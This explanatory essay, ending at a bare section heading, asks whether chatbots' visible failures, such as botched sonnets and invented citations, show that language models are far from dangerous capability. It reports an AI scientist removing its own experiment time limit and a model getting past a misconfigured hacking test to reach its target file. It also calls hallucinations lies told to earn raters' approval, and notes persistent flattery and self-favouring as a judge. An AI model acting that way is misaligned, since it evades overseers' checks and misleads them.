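# What poor poetry and hallucination show about how close language models are to dangerous capability

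## The argument from visible failures and the terms it uses

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They write fluent essays and working computer code, but they also have visible failures, meaning mistakes that an ordinary user can see, such as a sonnet with too many lines or a citation to an article that nobody wrote. People who doubt that AI will soon cause severe harm often cite these failures as evidence. Those who fear such harm often reply that the failures are irrelevant. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "dangerous" means.

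*My first conversation with ChatGPT*, by the physicist David Deutsch, records a good example of a visible failure. Deutsch asked for a poem about electrons that scans, meaning one with a regular rhythm. He then asked for iambic pentameter, which has ten syllables to a line with the stress on every second one, and then for a Shakespearean sonnet. None of the results scanned. ChatGPT gave a passable definition of scanning when Deutsch asked for one, but began its next attempt with "In the depths of atoms small and round", which has nine syllables. Deutsch asked how many syllables the line had, and ChatGPT said ten. When he gave the right number, ChatGPT agreed and apologised, then began the next two versions with the same line. All three versions have sixteen lines, though each ends with a stanza announcing a sonnet of fourteen.

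This short exchange contains both a poor poem and several false statements. Deutsch drew no conclusion about danger from it, but other people do from similar exchanges. They argue that if a language model cannot count to ten, then talk of AI helping to build a weapon or escaping human control must be fantasy. The full argument has six steps, four of which usually go unstated.

1. (Stated) A chatbot wrote a bad poem or invented a source.
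2. (Hidden) The failure is real. The best current systems share it, even in competent hands.
3. (Hidden) It reflects a general lack, such as an inability to plan ahead, which would spoil other work too.
4. (Hidden) Causing severe harm requires whatever is lacking.
5. (Hidden) The lack will last.
6. (Stated) So AI is nowhere near dangerous.

Someone who claims only that today's systems are harmless can drop the fifth step, but a claim about the next decade needs it. The chain is also weaker than it feels, because a person who is 80% confident of each hidden premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This limits how much the poem can support the conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion 59% likely to be false, since AI could be far from dangerous for other reasons.

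### How a model writes, and two ways it goes wrong

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks it treats as single units, often short words or pieces of longer ones. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is written P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given all the earlier ones. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage.

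The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a large collection of human writing. Then they train it further towards answers that people or automatic tests rate well. VICE's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Bad At Poetry, According To Poets*, a 2023 article, blamed the first stage for the dull verse, reasoning that people in aggregate tend towards cliché, so a program that predicts their next word will too. Walt Hunter, one of the poets in the article, called the rhymes clunky and the metaphors tired.

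That is a judgement of taste, and other readers may not share it. Strict poetic forms leave less to argue about, because they have fixed rules of metre, rhyme, repetition or syllable count that anyone can check. The sonnet is one example. The sestina is a harder one, and it repeats the words at the ends of lines instead of rhyming them. The poet chooses six words to end the six lines of the first stanza, and the same words end the lines of the next five stanzas in a changing order. If the first stanza has them in the order 1 2 3 4 5 6, the second has 6 1 5 2 4 3, and the same shuffle produces each later stanza from the one before. A seventh stanza would return to the original order. The poem ends instead with a three-line envoi, or send-off, that uses all six words once more.

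Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who posts as emollick (2023), spent a year asking every AI he tried to write a sestina. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot came close, but added a stanza and botched the envoi. ChatGPT got the end-words wrong sooner, writing "strife" where a sestina requires "life" to be repeated. In March emollick (2023) reported that Google's Bard could not write a sestina at all, and that Bing and GPT-4 went wrong just before the envoi. These systems are long out of date, but Mollick's reaction is still of interest. He found it "pretty amazing" that a program could work with the form at all, while a reader looking for reassurance could have taken the extra stanza as proof that it could not.

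A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The standard example is an invented citation, and a false claim of "ten syllables" is another. Next-token prediction produces plausible text, and a reference with a likely author, a real journal and a sensible year is plausible whether or not the article exists. Hallucinations are less visible failures than bad poems. A reader can count a sonnet's lines on the screen but has to look for a cited article to discover that it doesn't exist.

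### Dangerous in which way

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a system cause severe harm or help a person cause it. The three dangers that come up most often in the debate require quite different abilities.

The first danger is that a system helps with cyberattacks. It finds a flaw in a piece of software, writes code to exploit it, and may then move into the rest of the network. Nearly all of this work is text. The second is that a system helps someone make or spread a biological weapon. The system would supply knowledge, or perhaps designs, and a person would still have to do the laboratory work. The third is that a system acts harmfully on its own, pursuing something its operators never wanted and would stop if they could. The worst versions of this danger require dangerous general capability, which is competence broad enough for a system to plan and carry out severely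 harmful projects across many fields with little human help. Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed them, mostly concern this third danger.

A person can believe in one of these dangers and dismiss another, as the computer scientist Cal Newport does in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). Newport holds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that such machines may be impossible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. But he also holds that the companies pursuing them have already done damage. His example is the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI badly wanted progress on a hacking test, so it removed restrictions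 from ordinary AI agents and ran them in poorly secured environments. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The case doesn't fit neatly into either the first danger or the third, since the harm came from a company's own experiment and no criminal had asked for help. It also poses a problem for anyone who infers from bad sonnets that language models are safe, because Newport firmly disbelieves in superintelligence and still thinks these models are already causing harm.

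### Far in which sense

"Nowhere near" is as loose as "dangerous". Distance can mean time, a gap in test scores, or a number of missing skills.

Forecasts measure closeness in time. On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, replied that Musk had made much the same prediction in April 2024 with an earlier date, and had not answered Marcus's two offers to bet him a million dollars.

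Test results give the second kind of distance. Scott Alexander (2024) reports in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* that OpenAI's o1 model, before its release in 2024, passed some high-school-level hacking challenges and failed the college-level ones. These results place the model between two levels of difficulty, but they don't show how many months it will take to reach the next level.

*A Bear Case*, an essay from about March 2025, is the clearest source for the third sense. It argues that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI, and it measures distance by the skills the models lack. One is agency, meaning the ability to stay on target through a long task after it has grown too complex for any memorised template. Another is the ability to apply a skill to problems unlike those in the training data.

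These measures do not convert into each other at any fixed rate, and in *A Bear Case* they diverge widely. The essay puts current models a long way off in skills, but it supposes that few insights remain to be found, guesses that finding them will take five to fifteen years, and expects that by default everyone will die within a year of somebody finding them. A reader who took away only "language models lack real agency" would be reassured, despite the essay's alarming forecast.

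### Sonnets, chess and the habit of moving the test

Poetry has served as a test of machine minds for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London on "The Mind of Mechanical Man". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) recounts that the *Times* centred its report the next day on Jefferson's remark that he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The mathematician Alan Turing, Jefferson's colleague at Manchester, replied in the paper a day later, "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets". He conceded that the comparison was a little unfair, since another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

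A flawless sonnet would not have met Jefferson's condition if the machine that wrote it felt nothing. The present-day argument still uses the sonnet as an example, but it depends only on whether the lines scan and the facts are true. This makes it more useful for discussing danger, because a machine can break into a computer without feeling anything.

The next year Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. The first sample question asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The reply is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Most people could say the same, so the interrogator learns nothing. The second question asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after half a minute, is 105621, which is wrong by a hundred.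 Turing doesn't comment on the error, though he says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. Whether or not Turing intended this one, the machine in his first example of machine thinking declines to write a poem and then gets a sum wrong.

Turing also answered Jefferson on his own terms, by imagining an oral examination in which the machine has to defend its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers. Deutsch's conversation was, in effect, an examination of that kind, and ChatGPT failed it. It could define metre but could not detect that its own line was a syllable short. After agreeing that the line had nine syllables,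 it offered the same line again as a correction. This is stronger evidence than a bad poem alone, because plenty of intelligent people write bad poems but few of them would make that mistake.

The same paper also bears on the fifth premise, that the lack will last. Turing listed claims that no machine would ever do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that people arrived at these claims by generalising from the machines they had seen, and that many of the limits they noticed came from small storage capacity. He compared this with English children who conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The comparison puts the burden on anyone who calls a limit permanent to explain what causes it, though it does not prove that any given limit will be overcome.

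Sometimes a program passes a supposed limit without gaining the abilities that were expected to come with it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. A program that good would have general intelligence, and might well answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quoted the passage after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had played its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, and judged that events had thoroughly disproved it. Deep Blue could only produce extraordinarily good moves, and could not have said what checkmate is. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov won that match by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting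 it. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, although it still could not step back from the game in this way.

Sceptics often cite the chess story as a warning against being impressed by brilliant results, and they are right that a narrow machine can produce them. But the story also weakens the fourth premise, because if world-class chess did not require general intelligence, some kinds of severe harm may not require it either.

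Alexander's essay follows the pattern up to 2024. People successively treated conversation, chess, matching pronouns to the right nouns in ambiguous sentences, and writing passable poetry as feats that would show real intelligence. Each time a machine managed one, they decided that it had been a poor test. Alexander offers three explanations. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to mimic, people may be too vain to grant it to machines, or intelligence may always look like search and pattern-matching once someone sees how it works. He endorses all three and leans towards the last.

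Alexander then finds the same pattern in judgements of danger. He writes that in 2010 people would have called an AI obviously dangerous if it lied to users to achieve its goals, did things its makers never wanted, and edited its own code or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 there were examples of each. An "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana removed the time limit on its own experiments. During the hacking evaluation, o1 couldn't reach its target file because the testers had set up the task wrongly, so it got into a misconfigured part of the system and created a new environment containing the file. Alexander also counts hallucinations as lies told to earn high marks from human raters. On that reading, an invented citation, which sceptics find reassuring, is a minor case of something people once listed as a warning sign. Nobody was frightened by these examples, and Alexander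 concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

Alexander acknowledges the limits of his examples. He passes on an explanation from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked closely at the Sakana case: the coding program showed a model an error and asked for a fix, so a time-out error naturally produced a fix that removed the time limit. Alexander also doesn't think some fake journal references should have made people afraid of GPT-4, but he complains that the lists for intelligence and for danger have both stopped working as tripwires.

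### The case from failures at its strongest, and the reply

Hardly any well-known sceptic defends the six-step argument as it stands. Marcus comes closest to its first half. His list of things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with in 2026 begins with "not make stuff up", and he adds that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. But he is arguing against Musk's timetable. Four weeks later he appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), so he clearly does not think that machines are safe to leave to their makers because they make things up.

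A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would still not be imminent. Part of the case rested on visible failures. The models of the day made simple mistakes in everyday use, such as treating an event of 2025 as the cause of one in 2024, and they scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which most people find easy. The post also cited surveys of experts, the absence of any clear effect on productivity, and the need for scientific breakthroughs that nobody could then foresee. One commenter objected that benchmark designers often choose puzzles because current models fail them, so a low score partly reflects that selection. Even if the forecast is correct, AI-assisted hacking could still be common in 2030.

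*A Bear Case* makes the best argument that visible failures reflect a deep limitation. It defends the third premise by pointing to how the failures are scattered. People's abilities vary by subject, so someone can be good at algebra and hopeless at French. According to the essay, a language model can do one task and fail at another so similar that any human who could do the first could do the second. The essay infers that the model is competent only on problems close to those whose solutions were in its training data, and that observers overrate its reach because they don't know what the data contained. Visible failures would then occur on problems too far from those solved in the data. Kaj Sotala drew a similar lesson from a collection of surprising reasoning failures that spring. If this is right, the fourth premise follows for at least one danger, since a system that takes over a company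 or a country on its own initiative has to handle unfamiliar problems reliably for months.

The essay acknowledges that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of its predictions. Mathematics has since become one of the fields where AI has advanced fastest, so this caveat now bears seriously on the whole forecast. The essay also predicts that language models will become very useful tools, which is all a human attacker needs them to be.

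The strongest form of the denial is that visible failures reveal almost nothing about danger. The best evidence for it is that failure and harm already occur side by side. The o1 model could not pass a college-level hacking challenge but still worked its way around its testers' mistake, and the cyber mayhem Newport describes comes from the same family of systems that Marcus catches making things up. For the first danger, this evidence seems close to decisive against the six-step argument. It is much weaker against *A Bear Case*, which is about long, self-directed projects, because o1's hacking was brief and opportunistic and used an opening its testers had left.

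A reader's comment on *A Bear Case* describes two reactions to the first capable language models. The general public judged the models by their current ability, saw reasoning mistakes that a three-year-old would make, and concluded that they were not intelligent. People who had followed AI research saw the same mistakes but were alarmed by the rate of progress, because no earlier machine had reached the level of a three-year-old. The essay's author answered that he had also been alarmed by GPT-3.5 in 2022, but had changed his mind after watching for two and a half years.

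## Checking that a failure is real and still present

The second step of the argument, that the failure is real and that the best current systems share it, is the easiest to check. A careful reader records the model and settings that produced the output, repeats the question, rewords it, and gives the model time to reason and the tools it would normally have. The reader also finds out how people do under the same conditions, then tries the newest models. Some famous failures disappear under these checks, while others have lasted for years.

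### What a system did and what it can do

In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), a collection of experiments with an early language model, Gwern Branwen observed that sampling, which means drawing outputs from a model, can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If a model writes a sonnet that scans, and hasn't copied it, it can write one. If it writes a bad sonnet, it may lack the ability, but the cause may also be an unlucky draw or a prompt that led it towards doggerel.

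The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a related point the same year in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Psychologists use "competence" for an ability that someone has and "performance" for what the person shows on a given occasion. A child who understands a question may still answer it wrongly out of shyness. Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected this distinction, and so risked mistaking superficial obstacles for deep differences.

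The distinction soon mattered in a dispute about whether ChatGPT was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had found that its behaviour changed over time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had lost any capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to get the old results. Someone who kept using the old prompts would have seen a real decline, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model could no longer do the task.

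In what researchers call elicitation, skilled people who want a model to succeed try many prompts, tools and repeated attempts, then train it further on the task. If it still fails, the ability is probably missing or very hard to bring out. A reasonable judgement doesn't require proof that the ability is absent. Requiring proof would take Branwen's point too far and make every claim of inability untestable, because somebody can always suppose that a better prompt exists.

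How hard a tester should work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the claim being tested. A hospital deciding whether to recommend a chatbot needs to know how it handles ordinary patients' everyday questions. Someone judging danger has to consider what a determined attacker could get out of the same model in months of trying, and a casual test will usually underestimate that.

### Recording the model and asking again

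"ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many models, so a report that ChatGPT failed leaves out most of what another person would need to repeat the test. Research records have the same gap. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) used 761 records from an earlier review of language-model evaluations. The review named a model for 728 of them, but 210 of those were listed only as ChatGPT, with no version specified. A useful record includes the exact model name, the date, the full prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the model could search the web or run code.

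The next step is to ask again, because models choose tokens randomly and the same prompt can produce both good and bad answers. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested whether 21 chatbots could spot the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different results for the same prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

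Suppose a model fails to write a correct sonnet in 20 attempts out of 20. If its true chance of success is *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A model that succeeds 14% of the time, or about one attempt in seven, would still fail all 20 attempts in a test about 5% of the time. Twenty failures in a row therefore rule out only success rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. After five failures, the limit is 45%. It takes 59 failures to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. For longer runs, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of failures.

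A success rate of 14% would irritate a poet, but it could be quite enough for someone with a checker (a program, instrument or person that can tell whether an output is correct). That person could discard the failures and keep trying, with about a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but those within one conversation are not, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. Deutsch's three poems all came from one chat, so they are closer to one attempt than three. A proper repeat starts a new conversation. Even then, 20 runs of one prompt measure the success rate only for that prompt.

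Repetition is more informative for some tasks than for others. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 exam and competition questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. Four failures on one question, taken alone, are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%, but if middling success rates were common, more questions would have had mixed results. A model that misses an exam question will therefore probably miss it again. This is less likely to hold for poems, because a poem involves hundreds of token choices and a single bad one can spoil a line.

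Repeating the prompt also corrects for people's tendency to post failures more than successes. If a million people each try a prompt that fails once in a thousand attempts, about a thousand of them will see a failure they might post, and hardly anyone will post the successes. Impressive examples are selected in the same way, so they need repeating too.

### Wording, reasoning time and tools

Rewording a prompt shows whether the failure is specific to that prompt. Someone testing metre could ask the model to put stressed syllables in capitals, or to write three drafts and choose one. The new wording must not supply the answer. ChatGPT agreed when Deutsch told it that its line had nine syllables, but this did not show whether it could count them.

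Reasoning time can matter far more than wording. Most leading models can now write out private reasoning before they answer, and the user or developer can often choose how much. A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's results at six levels of reasoning effort. On the foundation's standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at the low level and 62.7% at the maximum. It scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low level, so a little reasoning can be worse than none.

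Other settings can make as much difference as reasoning time. In July 2026, OpenAI's engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes information to a model and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

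OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later saw the same pattern in its own tests, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning and compact long conversations.

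The Decoder reported that ARC Prize told OpenAI its official scores use a standard setup, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons between models are fair. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard setup is sensible for comparing models or looking for their weaknesses, but the adapted setup is more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker would use a model with its normal memory switched on.

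When a model is tested with a more elaborate harness, its score may partly reflect the harness. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, and a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose a favorable setup. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a research harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The foundation describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Similarly, when a person picks the best of 20 computer-written poems, the quality of the chosen poem partly reflects that person's taste.

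### People under the same conditions

A failure counts as a machine weakness only if people would do better in the same position. Firestone suggested several ways to make the comparison fair, such as putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Someone writing a sonnet with a pencil can cross out a bad line, but a chatbot without a reasoning phase can't revise the words it has already produced. The human equivalent is making up a sonnet aloud without stopping, which very few people could do. By this test, failing Deutsch's syllable question does count as a machine weakness, because an ordinary adult can count the syllables in one line on their fingers.

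Test designers often describe their puzzles as solvable by 100% of people, which can be misread as meaning that each person can solve every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around the puzzles, reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. This shows that every puzzle can be solved without training, though one person attempting the whole set might well miss some. On the original ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and they reached 100% only when their results were combined.

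On ARC-AGI-3 the gap is wider because the score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as on whether the player finishes. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize's human baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed a level, which is a rather demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize found that Astra, with its memory intact, used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

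### How long published failures last

A failure that passes every other check may still belong to a model that nobody uses any more. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measured how often this happens ("LLM" stands for large language model). James Zou, who had compared versions of ChatGPT in 2023, and his Stanford colleague Owen Queen took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

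For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect against the models' release dates, then compared the line's value at 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has gone. A finding counts as expired when the ratio is 0.2 or less, so it can expire even if some models still show the effect strongly.

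| Verdict | Findings | What the group includes |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long documents, fabricating citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with two-step questions and with instructions spread over several turns, invented names of software packages, hallucinations in niche subjects, vulnerability to users who try to get round safeguards |
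| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own work when acting as a judge, giving praise that follows the user's preference, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had expired or become much weaker. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports that those that expired lasted about 16 months on average. They ranged from models overthinking simple arithmetic, which stopped about six weeks after researchers described it, to a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient", which lasted more than three years.

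Several of the failures that people most like to quote have expired. One is miscounting letters, the subject of the standard joke that language models couldn't count the letters "r" in "strawberry". Most of the findings that persisted or grew stronger concern what models prefer and how they judge. These are harder for a casual user to notice, because flattery and favouritism don't look like mistakes the way a wrong letter count does. The division between the two kinds is far from clean, though, since five of the nine findings about reasoning expired and so did six of the eleven about flattery and deception.

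For fabricated citations, Queen and Zou revisited a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 55% of the citations were fake. If the effect is measured as the share of fake citations, the finding expires once the trend falls to 11%. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best models' fabrication rate is at or close to zero.

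Fake citations have nevertheless become much more common in published work. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that authors had included 146,932 hallucinated ones in 2025 alone. The two results are compatible because Queen and Zou tested models, including some from late 2026, on a fixed set of prompts, whereas Yin counted what authors using whatever model they had left in their papers a year earlier. Yin's number is more useful for judging the effect on the scientific record, and Queen and Zou's for judging whether the best models must invent sources. Measuring the rates on harder questions would take a separate test.

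Queen and Zou's 44% applies only to widely cited findings, the ones developers were most likely to hear about and work on. Their trend lines include small models as well as the leading ones. Still, anyone who reads a two-year-old claim about what language models can't do has good reason to recheck it before repeating it. The failure may remain, since 28 of the 50 findings had not expired.

### Old models in new papers

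New papers often test old models, so a failure reported in recent research may no longer be present. Gabashvili examined 1,845 language model comparisons published between 2023 and November 2026. The median age of the newest identifiable model in each was 474 days, or 15.6 months, at publication. Among the 2026 papers, 69% tested only models that were at least a year old. Among the 2026 papers whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% were published after that successor's release.

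Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. For journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, which then took a median of 137 days to publish it. In papers posted online without waiting for a journal, the newest model's median age was 218 days. Gabashvili warns that a successor's release doesn't invalidate the earlier result, and the new model may be no better at the task. But someone who reads a typical journal article a year after publication is reading about a model that came out more than two years ago.

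Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes an Oxford study which found that chatbots often gave wrong health advice. The study's volunteers had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time the article appeared, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2. A newer model might not fix this failure, since the researchers traced most of the bad advice to the way people asked their questions. Turner found a clearer case in a biology-education paper of April 2026, which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper acknowledges this limitation in its discussion, but someone reading only the headline result could easily miss it.

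### The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2025 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests show that models can quickly overcome a reported failure, and that a change of setup can easily make their progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. The table separates the standard harness from the provider adapter, which lets a model use its developer's tools for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations.

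| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | – | – |
| Mar 2026 | Leading models at launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | under 1% | – |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
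| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* and its analysis of Astra. The o3 score is from François Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), the competition score from *ARC Prize 2025*, and the launch score from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The two standard scores for November are from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The competition strictly limited computing power, so the 24% understates what an unrestricted system could have done at the time.

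When GPT-6 came out, many people compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the higher score depended on the adapted setup. But even on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, which is a very large improvement.

A forum post from July 2026 shows how this affects arguments about danger. Its author surveyed the limitations of language models and thought that superintelligence would not be a big threat until most or all of those limitations were gone. The author considered spatial reasoning one of the largest gaps, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3. A commenter added that a 12-year-old could still beat a language model on ARC-AGI. Both were right about the scores at the time, but by 2 September a new model had scored over 60% on the standard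 setup and nearly 100% on the adapted one.

The other limits on the July list, including formulaic writing, poor judgement and vulnerability to manipulation, need separate tests because a high score at grid games has little bearing on them. The author had proposed using the rate of progress on such limits to judge how soon to expect greater danger, and progress on grid games, at least, was very fast.

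Current models also differ widely in ability. In November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and in October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. Someone using one of the smaller models could have recorded a real failure two months after the leading models had stopped failing in that way.

### Repaired examples and lasting limits

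A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that developers fixed the examples without fixing the weakness. Companies do respond to published criticism, and Axios describes them as eager to train their models on it. A commenter on the July post argued more generally that any test that becomes famous attracts special training and researchers' attention, after which a good score is little evidence of the model's other abilities. The commenter cited the ARC-AGI series as evidence, because models had struggled again with each new version.

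The scores partly support this. GPT-5.6 had almost mastered ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill at the first set of puzzles hadn't carried over to the second under the standard setup. Queen and Zou's results are open to the same objection, because their tests came from widely cited papers that developers could have trained on. Another commenter replied that ARC-AGI-3 was more than a small variation, since it replaced static puzzles with games, and that models seemed to learn whole categories of problems rather than single puzzles.

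A model is unlikely to have trained on the ARC-AGI-3 games used for official scores, because ARC Prize keeps them off the public site to reduce that risk. A company could still have trained a model on thousands of similar games. If so, the model would have learned a skill at unfamiliar grid games, which is more than a memorised answer but much less than the ability to handle any unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

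The sceptic can also point to failures that have survived many rounds of improvement. One is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions that start from B. For example, a model might correctly name a celebrity's mother but fail to name that woman's famous child. Another is failure on two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, which require the model to identify the director first. Queen and Zou classed both as structural limits that had weakened but not disappeared across models released over more than two years. These failures are better evidence for a claim about what language models lack than miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

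Developers may have fixed a well-known example without fixing the weakness behind it, and the best way to check is to invent a new example. A tester can replace "strawberry" with a made-up word of 17 letters, and a sonnet with a newly invented form, such as four lines of seven, four, nine and five syllables in which the last word of each line begins the next. If a model succeeds in most of 20 fresh attempts at several such forms, training on famous sonnets can't explain the result. If it fails nearly all of them with full reasoning time, while ordinary people with a pencil succeed, the tester has found a real and current failure and can start looking for its cause.

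## Finding the cause when models write weak poems

A model's poem can be bad because it breaks the rules of its form or because it follows them but is dull, and these faults have different causes. Models break form largely because of how they read and generate text, whereas dullness has more to do with the kinds of writing their training rewarded. The argument from visible failures depends on a different kind of cause, a general lack of ability such as an inability to plan ahead.

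### Why sound is hard to learn from tokens

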